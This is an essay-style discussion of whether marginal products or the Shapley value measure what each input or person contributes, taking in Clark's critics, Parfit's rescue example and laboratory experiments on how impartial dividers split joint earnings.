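Pullen objects that capital still contributes to output when its quantity is fixed, because the new worker uses the firm's capital and would produce nothing without it. He compares this to climbing a ladder, where only the climber moves but each step up also depends on the ladder. He would call the increase in output the "marginal product after labour", which describes when it happened without crediting it to labor alone. Other economists had made the same point much earlier. Herbert Davenport asked which leg of a three-legged stool holds it up, and W. M. Adriance noted that part of what one more fisherman adds to a catch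 comes from the crew's cooperation.

An extra worker often changes how everyone else works. Suppose 16 diggers have 16 spades and a seventeenth digger joins them. There is no spare spade, so the diggers take turns resting, and everyone digging is rested. They dig a longer ditch because all 17 now work differently, but the newcomer's marginal product is the whole gain.

Clark's defenders reasonably reply that people always take some background conditions for granted when they say what caused something. If a farmer fertilizes one of two identical plots and harvests 10 more bushels from it, the fertilizer produced those 10 bushels, even though it would have produced nothing without soil and rain. Likewise, the firm's output is 0.744 higher with the new worker than without. The economist Dennis Robertson took this side in 1931 against the playwright Bernard Shaw, who had written that nobody could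 say how much of a wheat crop the farmer and each laborer had grown. Robertson answered that economists had tools for doing exactly that.

The reply works for one small unit of labor, but Clark's conclusion was about all the labor. Removing all of it would reduce output by 16, which is more than labor's marginal-product share of 12. Likewise, we cannot tell from the farmer's 10 bushels how much of the whole harvest came from the fertilizer and how much from the soil.

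Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made this criticism in a 1982 review of a book by the economist P. T. Bauer. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprinted extracts in which Sen wrote that the view "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution". He accepted that marginal products are useful for deciding where to use additional resources, but denied that they show how much each resource produced.

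Paul Douglas, who wrote on wages in the 1930s, tried a different defense, borrowed from Friedrich von Wieser. On this view, economists only have to impute the extra product to the right input, without finding out what each input made. This avoids the problem of joint causes but gives up Clark's moral argument. Imputing an amount to someone means deciding how to assign it, so the payment can no longer be justified as returning what that person made.

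Pullen goes further and mistakenly rejects marginal products even as a guide for employers. He argues that a firm that pays workers their whole marginal product will have nothing left to cover its capital and will soon be bankrupt. But at a wage of 0.75, the firm pays 12 for labor and has 4 left for capital, because the earlier units of labor added more than 0.75 each. If the firm followed Pullen's advice and added 0.25 of capital costs to the wage of each unit of labor, it would stop hiring at about 5 units, where the marginal product of labor is 1. It would then produce 6.75, pay 3.80 in wages and 4 for capital, and lose about 1.05. The objection from joint causes undermines Clark's account of who produced what, but not the rule for how many workers to hire.

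### Why adding up is not enough

Because this firm has constant returns, its marginal-product shares add up to total output. Labor could therefore have created 12 of that output and capital the other 4, so Clark's account is at least consistent.

But many other divisions are consistent in the same sense, including an equal split of 8 and 8. To show that 12 and 4 measure what each input caused, Clark would also need to connect the shares to what happened in the firm.

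That connection is hard to find, because a marginal product depends on what would happen at quantities the firm does not use. Imagine a second firm that produces L^(1/4) · K^(3/4). With 16 units of each input, it also produces 16, and its workers could be making the same movements with the same machines. The firms would then differ only in how output would change if the quantities changed, yet labor's share is 12 in the first firm and 4 in the second. Both divisions exhaust the output. If an engineer at the second firm found an easier way to replace machines with workers, labor's marginal product could rise even if the firm kept producing as before. An employer would want to know this, but it would be odd to conclude that the workers had started to create more of the product.

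If the first firm grew from nothing in fixed proportions, each unit of labor would add 0.75 when it arrived, for a total of 12. This total has a real meaning, but it describes only one imaginary history of the firm. If all the capital came first, labor would add 16. Sen called the idea that marginal products reveal who produced what a fiction, "more convenient for some than for others".

### Whether the Shapley value gives better credit

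Pullen describes a man who can dig 10 meters of ditch a day with bare hands and 200 with a spade. Taking away the spade loses 190 meters, so we might credit the spade with 95 percent of the ditch. But taking away the man loses all 200, because a spade digs nothing by itself. The Shapley value averages what each adds over the two orders in which they can be brought in. The man adds 10 meters if he comes first and 200 if he comes second, an average of 105. The spade adds 0 if it comes first and 190 if it comes second, an average of 95.

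In another of Pullen's examples, two men earn $10 for rolling a log that neither can move alone. He says that marginal productivity theory would give the whole $10 to the second man to arrive, but the theory implies equal pay for identical workers. Like the two partners who earn nothing apart, the men need each other to earn anything, and the Shapley value sensibly gives each $5.

But it is not clear that these averages measure anything about the ditch. Suppose one person owns the spade's blade and another owns its handle, and each part is useless without the other. The man's Shapley value falls from 105 meters to about 73, and the two owners get about 63 each. When people divide money, a change like this may reflect their bargaining power, as it did when workers formed a union. It is much harder to believe that the amount of ditch a man dug depends on whether his spade has one owner or two.

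Grouping is less of a problem when the question is which people deserve praise or blame, because a person is a more natural unit than a spade or a firm. In 2019, Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern proposed working out how much blame each possible group bears for failing to prevent a bad outcome, then using the Shapley value to divide that blame among individuals. Someone still has to decide whom to include, and adding a bystander who could also have helped reduces everyone else's share.

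In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to distrust shares of a total. Suppose it takes four people to rescue 100 trapped miners and five are available, one of whom could instead go elsewhere and save 10 other lives alone. If this person goes, 110 people will be saved instead of 100, because the other four can still rescue the miners. But an equal share of a rescue by four people is 25 lives, which makes staying look better than saving 10. The Shapley value would be just as misleading, since it gives each of the five people 20 of the 100 lives. A supporter could fairly answer that the Shapley value is meant to divide credit afterwards, not to guide the choice, but must then accept that someone can be credited with 20 lives when their presence made no difference to how many survived.

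### From contribution to desert

Clark's moral conclusion would not follow even if economists could measure contributions perfectly. One reason is that people also receive income from what they own. Bauer had written that the incomes of relatively prosperous people are normally produced by them "and the resources they own". In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Sen answered that this counts owning productive things as a way of being productive, which needs a justification. Bauer replied that people who object to inherited wealth should explain why they do not also want to correct for intelligence and good looks. This is a difficulty for those who object only to inheritance, but others would accept the comparison and conclude that nobody deserves the rewards of natural talent either.

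A marginal product measured in money also depends on prices. Sen observed that an Indian barber may give haircuts as good as a British barber's but will earn far less. Bauer replied that nobody is taking income from the Indian barber. Even if that is true, the price of a haircut depends partly on how rich the customers are, which has little to do with the barber.

A marginal product also depends on how many other people can do the same work. On the field that yields a crop worth 95 with one peasant and 100 with two, the first peasant's marginal product falls from 95 to 5 when the second arrives, even if the first works just as hard. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a person's moral worth does not vary in this way. Davenport had already written that what someone gets under competition gives "no safe report of what under the ordinances of God he deserves".

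In *Desert*, Hurka (2014) responds to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's general version of this argument. Scheffler holds that what people deserve depends only on facts about them, while a just share of resources also depends on facts about others. He concludes that desert can help to justify punishment but cannot be the foundation of economic justice. Hurka treats desert as having both an individualistic and a holistic side. If that is right, the fact that a share changes when other workers arrive does not by itself make it undeserved. But Clark's supporters would still have to explain why people deserve to be paid according to their marginal effect rather than their effort or need.

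In *Toward a Definition of Economic Justice*, Thurow (1973) treats reward by marginal product as one version of merit, and merit as one of several standards of fairness. Another standard is that a fair distribution is the one that generates the most agreement. By that standard, it makes sense to ask people how they would divide a joint gain.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In 1954, the mathematicians Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering published a small experiment on games with several players, who were paid in proportion to their winnings. In some games, the players could make only a few kinds of formal bids and did not know who their opponents were. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, the results gave mixed support to the theories, and players in symmetric games often agreed on equal divisions. The four recommended using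 asymmetric games in future, so that no division would be obviously fair. They also advised against keeping the same people together, because players tended to treat a series of games as one long game.

Equal divisions in bargaining do not prove that people care about fairness. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that bargainers often choose a prominent outcome because it is easy to agree on. A player may also accept a small share because someone else bargained better.

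Later bargaining experiments have the same limitation. In an experiment that Nash and three colleagues reported in 2012, groups of three played a game 40 times and chose one member each time to divide the money. The chosen member always either took the largest share or split the money equally.

Theorists have also designed bargaining procedures that should lead to the Shapley value on average if everyone plays rationally. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Nash Program*, compared such procedures with looser versions of the same bargaining and found that all the players joined together significantly more often under the looser ones. A proof that a procedure leads to the Shapley value in equilibrium is not enough to recommend it, since real players may fail to reach a full agreement.

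### Impartial dividers

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020), de Clippel and Rozen aimed to separate fairness from bargaining by asking 286 people at Brown University to divide money among three others. The dividers' own pay did not depend on their choices. Each divider saw up to seven games, which listed what each pair of recipients and all three together could earn. A recipient alone always earned nothing.

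The experiment had three versions. In the quiz version, recipients won objects by answering questions, and combinations of objects, such as a left and a right shoe, were worth money. In the random version, recipients received the same objects without a quiz. In both versions, the experimenters paid the recipients according to one randomly chosen decision. The third version used imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, and every amount was ten times as large.

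In one game, the trio could earn $900 and the three possible duos could earn $800, $600 and $400. The Shapley value is $400, $300 and $200, and the only division in the core is $500, $300 and $100. On average, people chose about $374, $296 and $231.

Another game has the same structure as the market with one left glove and two right gloves, so one recipient is indispensable.

| Division | Indispensable recipient | Other two together |
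|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33% | 67% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 33% |
| Core | 100% | 0% |
| Average choice, quiz | 44% | 56% |
| Average choice, random | 46% | 54% |
| Average choice, musicians | 54% | 46% |

The average choices fall between the equal split and the Shapley value, and this was the general pattern. de Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 people who divided the money unequally among three identical recipients, and fitted a weighted average of the two rules to the remaining choices. The weight on the Shapley value was 37 percent in both the quiz and random versions and 61 percent for the musicians. The fitted weighted averages explained at least 97 percent of the variation in the average choices.

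The averages don't show how much people disagreed. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing to any group, so both the Shapley value and the core give the third nothing.

| Choice | Quiz | Random | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for the third recipient | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| Equal split | 41% | 51% | 26% |
| Between the equal split and the Shapley value | 16% | 12% | 41% |

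Few people followed the core consistently. In one game, two of the duos could earn $400 each, the third duo $200 and the trio $500. The only division in the core is $300, $100 and $100, and 21 of the 85 people who divided the musicians' earnings chose it. But only 5 of those 21 also followed the core in the glove game, where it gives two musicians nothing. Perhaps people accept that a strong coalition should get what it could earn alone, but are unwilling to leave anyone with nothing.

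The evidence for the Shapley value is weaker than the close fit suggests. In four of the seven games, including the glove game, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between the equal split and the only division in the core, so a mixture of equality and the core fits each of those games just as well. The two mixtures can be distinguished only by comparing games. In the quiz version, the first recipient's average share in the glove game was 33 percent of the way from an equal split to the Shapley value, and 16 percent of the way to the core. In the game where the third recipient adds nothing, it was 43 percent of the way to $30, which is the first recipient's share under both the Shapley value and the nucleolus. The weight on the Shapley value therefore has to vary between 33 and 43 percent, while the weight on the nucleolus, which equals the core in the glove game, has to vary between 16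 and 43 percent. This favors the Shapley value, but not by enough to rule out other explanations.

In the quiz version, the mixture described 93 percent of people better than the nucleolus or another egalitarian rule did. But it had an advantage because it includes the equal split, which many people chose.

The result also seems to depend on recipients earning nothing alone. Two later crowdsourced experiments, with 75 and 74 participants, varied what single players could earn. People's divisions were very consistent, but they had little to do with the Shapley value and gave much more weight to what each player could earn alone. The divisions also violated additivity, which the average choices at Brown had mostly satisfied.

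### What people's choices can settle

These experiments can test the claim that a rule is obvious, but they cannot show whether it is fair, since most people could be wrong. Between 65 and 73 percent of people at Brown gave something to the recipient who added nothing, so supporters of the Shapley value cannot defend the null-player condition by saying that everyone accepts it. They can still argue that people should accept it.

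The choices are also weak evidence about how people measure contributions. Someone who gives $10 to a recipient who added nothing may do so out of kindness, while believing that the recipient contributed nothing. Experimenters could separate kindness from beliefs about contribution by asking people how much each recipient contributed before asking them to divide the money.

Dividers in the quiz version did not know how hard the questions were or how well each recipient had done. As de Clippel and Rozen point out, many may have treated the amounts as random in both versions. The nearly identical results of the quiz and random versions are therefore weak evidence that people don't care whether recipients earned their position. A better test of desert would tell dividers who had worked hard and who had been lucky.

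Someone who thinks a fair division is the one people agree on most should give these results more weight. But the results still do not support a single rule. In the quiz version, the average choice gave the third recipient about $11, but most people chose either $20 or nothing.
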